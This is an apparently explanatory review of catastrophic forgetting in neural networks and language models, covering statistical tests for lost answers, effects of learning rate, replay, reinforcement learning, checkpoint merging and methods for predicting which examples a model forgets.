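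Cho and colleagues used five seeds in their main comparisons and reported the standard error of retention. In one of their smaller experiments, with only two seeds, accuracy on the new task rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points with a standard error of 5.1, so a single run would have been a poor guide to the usual effect of that training.

### McNemar's test

Researchers often use McNemar's test (1947) to decide whether a change in accuracy could be due to chance. The test ignores questions the model got right both times or wrong both times. If the model is equally good before and after training, each remaining question is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split between losses and gains at least as uneven as the observed one.

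Comparing the two models' answers question by question makes better use of the data than comparing their accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that when accuracy is about 50% and 10% of the answers flip, treating the sets as separate overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Their version of the test checks only for declines. It detected the fall of 0.79 percentage points with 8-bit attention (p = 0.00002), but found no decline in any of the four comparisons where the model stayed the same.

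However, McNemar's test does not measure how many answers a model has lost. Two rows of the table below are invented examples with the same net loss, but the model with five times as many losses has the larger p-value. The other two rows come from Zhang and Fan's experiments.

| Comparison | Lost | Gained | Net loss | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First invented example | 40 | 25 | 15 | 0.08 |
| Second invented example | 200 | 185 | 15 | 0.48 |
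| Zhang and Fan, model after several rounds | 135 | 95 | 40 | 0.010 |
| Zhang and Fan, model retrained from the original | 50 | 49 | 1 | 1.000 |

Zhang and Fan had fine-tuned their model in rounds, each starting from an earlier fine-tuned version. The version they deployed lost 135 answers and gained 95, reducing accuracy from 70.9% to 67.9%. They then trained a new version directly from the original model, with larger batches and training data that another language model had checked for factual accuracy. This version lost 50 answers and gained 49.

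Zhang and Fan conclude that retraining "completely eliminates" forgetting, but their test supports only the narrower claim that they found no net decline. The retrained model still got 50 questions wrong that the original had right, or 5.2% of the original's correct answers. This was a large improvement on the earlier version, which lost 14.0%, and they note that the total number of flips fell from 230 to 99. To judge how many of the 50 were due to chance, we would need to know how many answers change when the original model repeats the test.

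Kübler and colleagues similarly disagree with Dutta and colleagues, who treat frequent flips as a sign of damage. In the version with 8-bit weights and activations, 8.71% of the answers flipped but accuracy did not fall. Kübler and colleagues see no cause for concern, and argue that there is no natural flip rate to test against because even unchanged models produce flips. But in their own control runs only 1.3% to 2.8% of answers flipped, so the lower-precision model changed many more answers than rerunning it would explain. Some of those answers may have been borderline, so the flips alone don't show that the model lost knowledge.

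Testing many models or subjects also increases the risk of a false alarm. Zhang and Fan compared nine fine-tuned versions with the original, and seven had p-values below 0.05 or just above it. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0056, and only two versions met that threshold. The other declines may still be real, especially since all the chained versions got worse, but those versions share much of their training, so they are not independent evidence.

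For a model tested on several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues suggest finding the largest decline relative to its expected noise, then simulating how often chance would produce a decline at least that large on one or more of them. They also pool the flips from all the benchmarks, which better detects a small decline spread across many of them.

### A measuring procedure

A sound measurement of lost answers would follow these steps:

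1. Use the same questions, prompt, temperature, software, hardware and scoring rules before and after the update. Check the main result with at least one other prompt.
2. Test the old model several times. Count how many answers go from right to wrong between runs, which gives the control value of F.
3. Test the updated model the same number of times. Report F, G and retention as averages over the runs, next to the control values.
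4. Use some of the old model's runs to select questions that it reliably gets right. Measure the success rate on those questions in its remaining runs, then in the updated model's runs. The difference estimates how much of its reliable performance the update has damaged.
5. Use McNemar's test to decide whether there has been a net decline, allowing for the number of comparisons. Repeated answers to one question don't count as separate questions. Do not treat a large p-value as evidence that the model has lost nothing.
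6. To draw conclusions about a training method, repeat the training with other seeds and report how much the losses vary. Questions that every copy loses are the best candidates for losses caused by the new data.

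## How much do language models forget when they are trained further?

Training a language model on a few narrow tasks in a row can lower its score on a general knowledge test to the level of guessing. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models with one to seven billion weights on five writing tasks, one after another. The tasks were simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. These are some of the models' accuracies before the first task and after the last:

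| Model | Knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion weights | 27.2% to 23.8% | 47.4% to 42.0% | 36.8% to 27.3% |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.1% to 25.6% | 59.2% to 49.2% | 48.8% to 33.1% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 37.3% to 24.1% | 58.7% to 40.4% | 41.4% to 27.6% |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 39.3% to 29.9% | 60.1% to 53.7% | 44.5% to 37.6% |

Luo and colleagues tested models after each of the five tasks and measured forgetting as the average drop relative to the starting score. On knowledge questions, forgetting rose with the size of BLOOMZ, from 9.5% for the smallest version to 18.4% for the largest. But the smallest version had less room to fall, because it started only about two points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The largest started higher, and both finished close to 25%.

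Reading comprehension gives a fairer comparison because the models finished above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The smallest BLOOMZ model started 11.8 points above guessing and finished 2.3 points above it, so it kept 19% of that margin. The largest started 23.8 points above and finished 8.1 above, so it kept 34%. The larger model therefore kept a greater share of its margin over guessing, although it forgot more by Luo and colleagues' measure (26.8% against 18.0%).

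Alpaca, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, forgot much less than LLaMA when trained further. Luo and colleagues conclude that general instruction training protects a model in later fine-tuning. The evidence from their other pair of models is less clear, because BLOOMZ forgot more by their measure than BLOOM, the model it came from. To test the idea directly, they also mixed 10,000 general instructions into the five tasks. LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU then fell from 34.7% to 30%, compared with 26.8% without the added instructions. All these results come from training on the tasks in one order.

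### The learning rate

Cho and colleagues show that forgetting can depend strongly on the learning rate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B at five learning rates on 1,024 examples from C-STANCE, where the model must decide whether a Chinese text is for, against or neutral on a topic. They then tested the model on the same four other tasks as in their experiment with medical exam questions. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, averaged over two training seeds.

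| Learning rate | New task | Mean of other tasks | Worst other task | Retention on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9% |

At a learning rate of 0.000003, mean accuracy on the other tasks fell by only three percentage points, although the model got nearly 18% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. At the highest rate, it may have lost almost all of its ability on these tasks. Two of the four tasks have two answer options, one has four, and the arithmetic task requires a number, so even a model that guessed would still keep about 50%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its right answers, an average of 31%.

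The highest rate also made the model slightly worse at the new task, so the forgetting at that rate came from failed training rather than from learning the task. The larger Qwen3-4B did better at the same rate, 0.00001, gaining 27.7 points on C-STANCE while its mean accuracy on the other tasks fell by 4.3 points. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

Fine-tuning at a low learning rate normally takes more computing time. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English, then fine-tuned them until they reached a fixed loss on Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting, up to a point, but halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps. The researchers also found that a high rate during the original English training reduced later forgetting, and they connect this with earlier evidence that high rates lead to flatter regions of the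 loss.

### Spare capacity and old data

The longer Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with six million weights, the more it forgot when it learned Spanish, because it had less spare capacity. When they trained models of different sizes to the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. These findings matter for small commercial models, which developers may train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, compared with the roughly 7 to 20 tokens per weight that make the best use of a fixed amount of computing.

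Replay had a larger effect than size. It also let Marek and colleagues use high learning rates without the usual forgetting. Developers rarely publish a model's pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. In the experiment with four arithmetic and sorting tasks, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks. Mixing these examples into the training data eliminated the forgetting.

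They then fine-tuned a released model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated replay text by giving the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling web pages and code. Penalizing the model for changing its predictions on this text almost eliminated the drop in its average accuracy on three benchmarks.

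Penalising changes in the Llama model's predictions on replay text worked equally well when the text came from the pretraining data of another model, Olmo 3. But training the Llama model to predict that text in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay at all, possibly because the text was new material to learn.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from a dataset, while reinforcement learning uses answers the model generates itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared models with similar accuracy on the new task. Reinforcement learning barely changed the average score on six unrelated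 benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it considerably, especially after training on mathematics.

One explanation for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training is that it changes the model's answers less. Suppose a model has two correct answers to a question, which it gives with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and is otherwise wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the correct ones, their probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2. A supervised dataset might contain only the rarer correct answer, and training on it would push that answer's probability towards 1.

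KL divergence measures the size of these changes. Weighted by the new probabilities, it is log 2 (0.69) in the reinforcement learning case and log 10 (2.30) in the supervised one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping the right answers in their original proportions gives the smallest divergence of any change that makes every answer right. They also prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest such solution, but under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

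To test the explanation, they trained a small network to recognise clothing and to classify digits as odd or even, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network had many ways to succeed. KL divergence on the digits, this time weighted by the old probabilities, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%.

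The most convincing result came when Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers and trained it on those. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so supervised training does not always cause more forgetting. Forgetting depends on how far the answers in the dataset are from those the model would have given. In the language model experiments, the supervised answers for mathematics and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

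Another research group suggested that reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it also learns from wrong answers. In the chemistry experiment, a version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as the full method. A method that used wrong answers from another model did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

The link with KL divergence was weaker in language models, where it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know why a large change in answers to the new task should harm performance on old tasks. They measured forgetting as the drop in average benchmark accuracy, so gains on some benchmarks may have hidden losses on others. Kumar and colleagues trained their navigation model with reinforcement learning, and it lost 40% of its counting score while its average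 score stayed level.

Longer training may also weaken the advantage. Phan, Yang and colleagues report in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that prolonged reinforcement learning can damage basic skills such as perception unless developers guard against this. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on models with up to 80 billion weights. Fine-tuning on instructions changed the models most. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, changed them less and partly restored some lost abilities.

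### Problems solved and then failed

Li and colleagues looked for forgetting within the subject a model is learning. They compared 13 released reasoning models with the models they came from, on two mathematics tests and one science test. The share of questions lost (F), averaged over the three tests, ranged from 6.1% to 16.0%. The four largest models, with 32 billion weights each, lost 6.1% to 7.3%.

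Temporal forgetting, which also counts problems solved at earlier checkpoints, can be much larger. In one run with a 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model, the checkpoints together solved 23 of the 30 problems (76.7%) from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but the last checkpoint solved only 9 (30%).

Li and colleagues also trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems with each method. All three had a lower average temporal forgetting score after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 25.2% and 29.5%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' findings, though the gap is modest and lucky answers inflate both scores.

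An experiment with a fixed number of attempts gives better evidence that the losses are real. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each problem, either all from the last checkpoint or spread over eight checkpoints. Spreading the answers over eight checkpoints raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on another competition and 4 on AIME 2025. If every checkpoint had the same chance of solving each problem, spreading the attempts would make no difference on average, so some earlier checkpoints must have been better than the last at particular problems.

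### Released models before and after training

Unlike Luo and colleagues, who chose a sequence of tasks for their experiment, Harmon and colleagues compared models that developers had already released with earlier versions of those models. They tested about 30 pairs on 12 benchmarks and sorted the questions into nine categories, including logic, mathematics and culture. Most of the models are from the Qwen2.5 family and have 3 to 32 billion weights.

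The table shows the range of answers lost and gained across the pairs, as shares of all questions, using Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing. Continued pretraining means training on a large body of specialised text. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem before answering.

| Further training | Pairs | Lost | Gained |
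|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4% to 12.9% | 4.2% to 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7% to 13.0% | 7.4% to 11.4% |
| Reasoning, starting from a base model | 5 | 5.4% to 21.4% | 6.7% to 15.4% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6% to 7.7% | 5.8% to 9.1% |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3% to 28.8% | 1.4% to 9.7% |

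Continued pretraining on one subject did little to improve abilities outside it. The four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder lost 6.4% to 8.0% of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math lost 12.9% overall and 20.0% in the liberal arts, where it gained only 1.6%.

Instruction tuning produced more balanced changes. The 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 lost 8.0% and gained 8.9%, which would look like almost no change in average accuracy. The gains and losses often fell in different subjects. In mathematics, the 7-billion-weight version lost 4.2% and gained 19.0%, while in culture it lost 16.5% and gained 5.2%.

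Reasoning training from a base model widened this contrast. QwQ-32B gained 22.5% and lost 1.5% in mathematics, but gained 2.9% and lost 15.7% in culture. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which often failed to follow the prompt, had the highest loss in this group, at 21.4%.

Harmon and colleagues report the heaviest losses in culture and knowledge. The culture category has only two tests, on sports and on film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes a test of counting objects. Most of the factual subjects in MMLU fall under liberal arts or science, where QwQ-32B lost only 3.1% and 2.2% respectively. The results therefore don't show that reasoning training causes a broad loss of facts.

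Instruction-tuned models changed little when developers trained them further on a small set of reasoning examples. LIMO, with 32 billion weights, lost 2.6% and gained 6.2%. With larger datasets, the results varied widely. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed the model. Two models trained for programming lost 14.9% and 17.7%, partly because they put their answers inside code or gave a number instead of the required letter.

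OpenMath2 had the largest loss, 28.8%, which was more than half of what its starting model knew. However, it may be in the wrong group. Its published maximum possible losses match those of the base Llama 3.1 model in every category the two tables share, so the comparison apparently started from a base model rather than an instruction-tuned one.

Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for large datasets. Models trained on a broad mix of subjects seemed to forget less than those trained on code alone, but the models also differed in other ways.

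### Do larger models forget less?

In most of Harmon and colleagues' comparisons, larger models lost fewer answers. The pattern is clearer when we divide the loss by the share of answers that the starting model knew, shown in brackets:

| Further training of Qwen2.5 | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 6.8% (13%) | 7.6% (13%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.4% (9%) |
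| Instruction tuning | 8.5% (17%) | 8.2% (14%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.7% (9%) |
| Instruction tuning of the code models | 13.0% (27%) | 10.9% (19%) | 8.9% (13%) | 8.4% (12%) |
| Reasoning on a small dataset (s1.1) | Not tested | 7.7% (12%) | 5.3% (7%) | 3.9% (5%) |

After continued pretraining on code, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model newly got wrong a larger share of all questions than the 3-billion-parameter model did, but a smaller share of the questions it had answered correctly before.

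This agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues' earlier finding that larger pretrained image networks forget less. It conflicts with Luo and colleagues' conclusion, but that conclusion depends on a measure that penalises models for scoring well above chance at the start.

Shenfeld and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Harmon and colleagues. They repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and at every size high accuracy on chemistry came with a substantial drop elsewhere. However, they compared models across a range of accuracies on the new task, while Harmon and colleagues took each released model as it was. A large model that already does well may need less change to reach its developer's target, and so may forget less.

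### Merging two checkpoints

If further training damages a model, a developer might try to recover the losses by averaging its weights with those of the earlier version. This costs almost nothing and needs no old data:

merged weight = α × weight before training + (1 − α) × weight after training

When α is 0.8, the merged model is four-fifths of the way from the further-trained model back to the original. Harmon and colleagues tried this with three models of seven billion weights each, and it did not reliably help.

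The worst case was OpenThinker3, a reasoning model. Even with α at 0.8, the merged model's losses were 26.0% of all MMLU questions, or about 41% of those that its starting model, Qwen2.5-Instruct, knew. Its gains were only 2.2% of all questions. Averaging two sets of weights that each work well can produce a model that does not, and Harmon and colleagues found that this merged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer.

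Merging worked better with OpenThinker, an earlier model in the series. The merged version at 0.8 scored 67.3% on the corrected measure, compared with 66.1% for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 60.0% for OpenThinker. Even so, by the same measure, its losses relative to OpenThinker were 6.6% of all the questions, or 11% of those OpenThinker answered correctly.

The third merge, with Qwen2.5-Coder, also caused moderate losses, but its results may be mislabeled. The paper describes merging the base model with Coder, while nearly all the published ceilings match those of Coder and its instruction-tuned version.

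Harmon and colleagues suggest that their models had drifted too far apart to merge well, or that there were too few of them, since successful studies have often merged eight or more. They did not test either explanation.

### Why do released models appear to forget less?

Harmon and colleagues describe most of the forgetting they found as low to moderate, much less than many earlier studies reported. Earlier results were already mixed. The work they survey includes a study of continued pretraining in which most models kept improving, and one in which alignment training lowered MMLU scores by only about 2%. But their findings do differ from those of experiments like Luo and colleagues', and the difference has several possible causes.

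Harmon and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt, though only for continued pretraining. Adding worked examples reduced the apparent forgetting, and much of the reduction came from Coder models that had surrounded their answers with code. An earlier study that used plain questions could therefore have counted a change in answering style as forgetting.

The choice of measure does not explain the difference. Harmon and colleagues compared two measures using the same test results from the 7-billion-weight Coder model. The drop in average accuracy showed little forgetting, while counting example by example showed a moderate amount. Correcting for guessing lowers the example-by-example count, but a study that relied on average accuracy would usually have found less forgetting.

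The mix of training data has better experimental support as an explanation. Luo and colleagues' model forgot less when they added general instructions, and the replay experiments of Marek and colleagues also suggest that mixing in other data reduces forgetting. Cho and colleagues found that replay changed Qwen3-4B's average result on four untrained tasks from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of about one point, with almost the same improvement on C-STANCE. Developers commonly train on broad mixtures, so this could explain much of the gap, but none of these studies tested that by retraining a released model on a narrower mixture.

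The evidence on how the amount of training data affects forgetting is weaker. In Harmon and colleagues' comparisons, small reasoning datasets caused little forgetting, but large ones caused anything from almost none to the most severe. The models also came from different developers and differed in subject, learning rate and starting point. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, changing only the learning rate, with the same 1,024 examples, lowered a model's retention from 97% to roughly the level of guessing.

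Selection may contribute too. Developers usually test a model on general benchmarks before releasing it, and can discard a version that has become much worse. A sample of released models would then leave out many of the worst failures, which would appear in the results of a laboratory experiment.

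## Which examples are forgotten, and can that be predicted?

If developers could predict which examples a network would forget during an update, they could replay just those examples in training. In ordinary training runs, networks forget some images far more often than others, and the number of times each image is forgotten is fairly consistent between runs. Several researchers have since looked for measurements, taken before or early in an update, that predict which examples the network will forget.

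### Learned first, forgotten last

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, predict forgetting from how quickly the network learned an example in the first place:

learning speed = epochs in which the network got the example right ÷ all epochs of training on that task

An example that the network gets right from the second of ten epochs onwards has a learning speed of 0.9. The earlier ten-epoch record of forgetting events (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1) has a speed of 0.6. The score is lower if the network learns an example late, or learns it early and later forgets it. *Let's Agree to Agree* reports that networks of the same design learn a dataset in much the same order, so one network's scores help predict another's.

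Hacohen and Tuytelaars split CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50 classes and trained ten copies of ResNet-18 on one task and then the other, for 100 epochs per task and without replay. The networks mostly remembered the first-task test images they had learned quickly, but often misclassified the slowly learned ones as soon as the second task began. This test was task-incremental, and the class-incremental version showed the same pattern.

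The reported correlation between learning speed and remembering is 0.995, which greatly overstates how well we could predict whether a single image will be remembered. Hacohen and Tuytelaars first grouped the images by how many of the ten networks remembered them, then averaged the learning speeds within each group. The correlation is therefore calculated from at most eleven points, one for each count from zero to ten. Averaging over 400 images shrinks the random scatter by a factor of 20, so the averages can lie almost on a straight line even if single images vary widely.

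The definition of "remembered" also strengthens the correlation between learning speed and being remembered. An image counts as remembered if the network classifies it correctly at the end of both tasks, so images the network never learned count as not remembered, and they also have low learning speeds. A stricter test would use only images the network classified correctly at the end of the first task.

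The finding is still useful for choosing which images to replay. Hacohen and Tuytelaars discard a percentage of the fastest-learned images, which the network will probably remember anyway, and a percentage of the slowest, which it will probably forget anyway. They then store a random sample of the rest. The 2024 version calls this method Goldilocks, and the version published in 2025, *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*, calls it speed-based sampling. These are the average accuracies on both tasks when the network stored 4% or 40% of the first task's images:

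| Images stored for replay | CIFAR-10, 4% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 4% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.7% | 95.0% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Typical of their class | 88.4% | 94.5% | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| With the most varied gradients | 85.3% | 95.6% | 64.2% | 80.1% |
| Learned at medium speed | 89.0% | 96.0% | 71.5% | 80.6% |

The gain over random choice is 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. When storage is scarce, the paper's text recommends favouring quickly learned images, although some figure captions give the opposite advice. Results from the other two methods agree with the text. Choosing typical images, which networks tend to learn early, beat random choice only when the store was small. Choosing images with varied gradients, which favours slowly learned ones, helped only when the store was large.

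The best mixture stayed about the same whether the second task used different classes, involved judging how far an image had been rotated, or even had random labels. A developer could therefore tune the method before the second task is available, using the rotation task as a substitute. But the method needs several passes through the data to measure learning speed, so it can't be used on a stream in which each example appears only once.

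Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because a model must produce a right answer before training can reward it. Shen and colleagues point out that right answers are scarce early in training. If an update makes one too unlikely, the model may not produce it again in its limited number of attempts. Replaying earlier successes sped up learning on one of their tasks. Replay also gave a larger gain and less unrecovered loss than a penalty on changing the model's predictions, even at twice the learning rate.

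### Wrong labels and rare examples

A network may learn an image slowly because the label is wrong, because few other images resemble it, or because its whole category is difficult. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Pratyush Maini and three colleagues propose a measure to distinguish these causes. They randomly split the training data in half, train a network on the first half until it gets every example right, and then train it only on the second half. The second-split forgetting time of an example from the first half is the epoch of training on the second half after which the network never gets that example right again.

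In experiments by Maini and colleagues, networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and mostly kept examples from difficult categories. The dot product between gradients may explain why. If the first half of the data contains a frog labelled "ship", the many correctly labelled frogs in the second half each push the network away from that wrong answer. A rare example has few similar examples in the second half, so training on that half changes the network's answer to it very little. In a simplified linear model, Maini and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the network eventually forgets both mislabelled and rare examples, but forgets the mislabelled ones much sooner.

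They then gave 10% of the images wrong labels and tested how well several measures could find the mislabelled images. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
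| Share of epochs right, first half | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| Average confidence, first half | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.965 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.997 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.998 |

Maini and colleagues found that counting forgetting events was a poor way to find wrong labels. On two of their datasets, the mislabelled images had fewer forgetting events than the other images, the opposite of what Toneva and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues suspect that their networks learned many of the mislabelled images so late that they had little time left to forget them.

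Two measures did better than second-split forgetting time in their results, although they describe it as the best single measure on every dataset. Average confidence did slightly better on CIFAR-10. The share of epochs in which the network classified an example correctly, which is the same quantity as Hacohen and Tuytelaars' learning speed, did better on CIFAR-100.

The main advantage of the new measure is that it can be used to tell wrong labels from rarity. Maini and colleagues built a dataset in which some kinds of image were up to 16 times as common as others. Networks learned the rare kinds later, but how soon they forgot an image had little to do with how common its kind was. This difference matters when cleaning a dataset. Removing the slowest-learned images from CIFAR-10 lowered test accuracy more than removing images at random, since many of the slowest-learned images were unusual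 but useful. When some labels were wrong, removing the images that the network forgot soonest improved accuracy.

The measure was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between training seeds and 0.63 between network designs. However, it depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The network may forget nothing at a very low rate and almost everything at a very high one.

A model can lose an answer without losing knowledge, because some of the answers it was trained on are wrong. A language model that Maini and colleagues trained on film reviews soon stopped classifying the phrase "Lacks depth" as positive, a label that was wrong in the training data. If a test contains errors of this kind, a model that stops reproducing them will appear to have forgotten something.

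The network in Maini and colleagues' study remembered the difficult examples, whereas the networks in Hacohen and Tuytelaars' study forgot the slowly learned ones. Much of this difference is probably due to the new data used in the second stage of training. The second half of Maini's data contained the same categories as the first, so training on it continued to develop the skills that the difficult examples required. Hacohen and Tuytelaars' second task contained only new classes.

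*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) links forgetting to memorization, which is how much a network relies on having seen a particular example. The usual memorization score, as defined in *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), is the chance that a network gets an example right if it trained on that example, minus the chance if it did not. If these are 95% and 30%, the score is 0.65. Examples with higher scores were easier to forget when the network learned in stages, but accuracy on them stayed high when it kept full access to the old data. An approximation of the score that takes less computation also helped to choose which examples to store for replay, and high-scoring examples were more useful when the store was large.

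### Which old answers will a correction break?

All these measures give each example one score, regardless of what the network learns next. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to predict the effect of a particular update. They used three language models with 400 million to 3 billion weights, and corrected one mistake at a time by training the model on the example it got wrong, usually for 30 gradient steps. They then tested the model on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks that had been part of its earlier training. Of the examples the model had answered correctly before a correction, it typically got 1% to 10% wrong afterward.

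The damage was often hard to guess from the text. In one case, Jin and Ren corrected a multiple-choice question about research methods, and the model then failed to recognise that two questions about losing weight quickly meant the same thing. They traced this to the logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

| First token of the answer | Change in score on the corrected question | Score on the weight-loss question before | After |
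|---|---|---|---|
| "Duplicates" (right) | −3.78 | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "Not" (wrong) | −3.38 | −2.30 | −2.56 |

Neither token was a plausible answer to the research question, so the large changes in their scores did no harm there. But about a tenth of each change carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two scores were almost equal, and this reversed their order.

Jin and Ren built three forecasters. The simplest ignores the new example and predicts that an old answer will break if enough earlier corrections broke it. The second estimates how much of the change in token scores will carry over from the new example to the old one. The third learns how similar pairs of examples are from records of which corrections broke which answers, and also takes into account how often each old answer broke before.

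They graded the forecasts by F1, which is unrelated to the share lost (F). F1 combines precision, the share of predicted losses that happen, with recall, the share of actual losses that the forecaster predicted. If a forecaster lists 100 answers, and 50 of them are among the 80 that the update breaks, precision is 50%, recall is 62.5% and F1 is 55.6%.

| Forecast based on | 400 million weights, all trained | 780 million, all trained | 780 million, LoRA | 3 billion, LoRA |
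|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequency of breaking | 55.8% | 48.4% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Carry-over of token scores | 57.2% | 40.9% | 36.5% | 31.4% |
| Learned similarity and past frequency | 67.2% | 51.5% | 48.7% | 43.0% |

The explanation based on token scores forecast forgetting better than past frequency only on the smallest model. The learned similarity was always best, but on the larger models it beat past frequency by only 1.6 to 4.7 points. Much of the forecasters' success therefore comes from identifying old answers that are easily forgotten whatever the correction. On kinds of task that the forecaster had not trained on, its score fell from about 75% to 50%, compared with 46% for past frequency.

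Even an imperfect forecast can make replay much more effective. Jin and Ren corrected a series of mistakes in the smallest model, which lowered its accuracy on the old examples by 9.3% of its starting value. Replaying random examples reduced the drop to 5.8%, and replaying those that the best forecasting method predicted would be forgotten reduced it to 1.6%. Replaying the examples the model actually forgot would have reduced it to 0.9%, but finding them requires running the model on all the old examples after every correction. The replayed examples came from the same 3,600 used to measure accuracy, which makes the benefit of replay look larger, but Jin and Ren report the same trends on separate examples.

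### Filling in a table of losses

In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren trained OLMo-7B on whole tasks and measured how much its loss rose on pretraining documents. They put the results in a table of about 12 million entries, with a row for each of the 85 tasks and a column for each document.

If forgetting followed the simplest pattern, every entry would be the product of two numbers, one for how much damage the task does and one for how fragile the document is. Mathematicians say that such a table has rank 1. Here is an invented example:

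| | Document A (fragility 0.1) | Document B (0.2) | Document C (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (damage 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Task 2 (damage 3) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In a rank-1 table, the same document is the most fragile whichever task the model learns. A rank-3 table is the sum of three rank-1 tables, so which documents are forgotten most can depend on the task. OLMo-7B, for example, forgot documents from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions, less when it learned to summarise and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks.

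A rank-1 approximation accounted for more than half of the variation in the OLMo tables, and a rank-3 approximation for at least about 69%. Storing a rank-3 approximation of a table this size takes about 426,000 numbers instead of 12 million. The pattern was simpler in some older models, where rank 3 accounted for over 88% of the variation in a comparison on 19 tasks. It was more complicated in the newer OLMo2, where rank 3 accounted for around 65%. Forgetting may therefore be harder to predict in more capable models.

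Because the pattern is simple, a few entries in a new row can be used to predict the rest, much as a film service predicts a customer's ratings from the few films they have rated. Suppose a third task raises the loss on document A by 0.05. The task's damage must then be 0.5, so we can expect rises of 0.1 on document B and 0.2 on document C. Jin and Ren measured 30 old examples, such as documents, after each new task and predicted the rest. In the instruction-tuned OLMo model, they predicted which right answers would become wrong with an F1 of 58.2%, compared with 6.4% for random guessing. On less familiar kinds of task, the F1 was 42.9%.

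But a simpler method, which adds a fixed number for each task to a fixed number for each example, scored 55.8% and 43.6% on the same two tests. As in the earlier study, most of the success came from knowing which examples were fragile. When predicting how much loss would rise on familiar kinds of task, the more flexible method had 22% less error than the simpler one on MPT-7B, but almost the same error on OLMo-1B.

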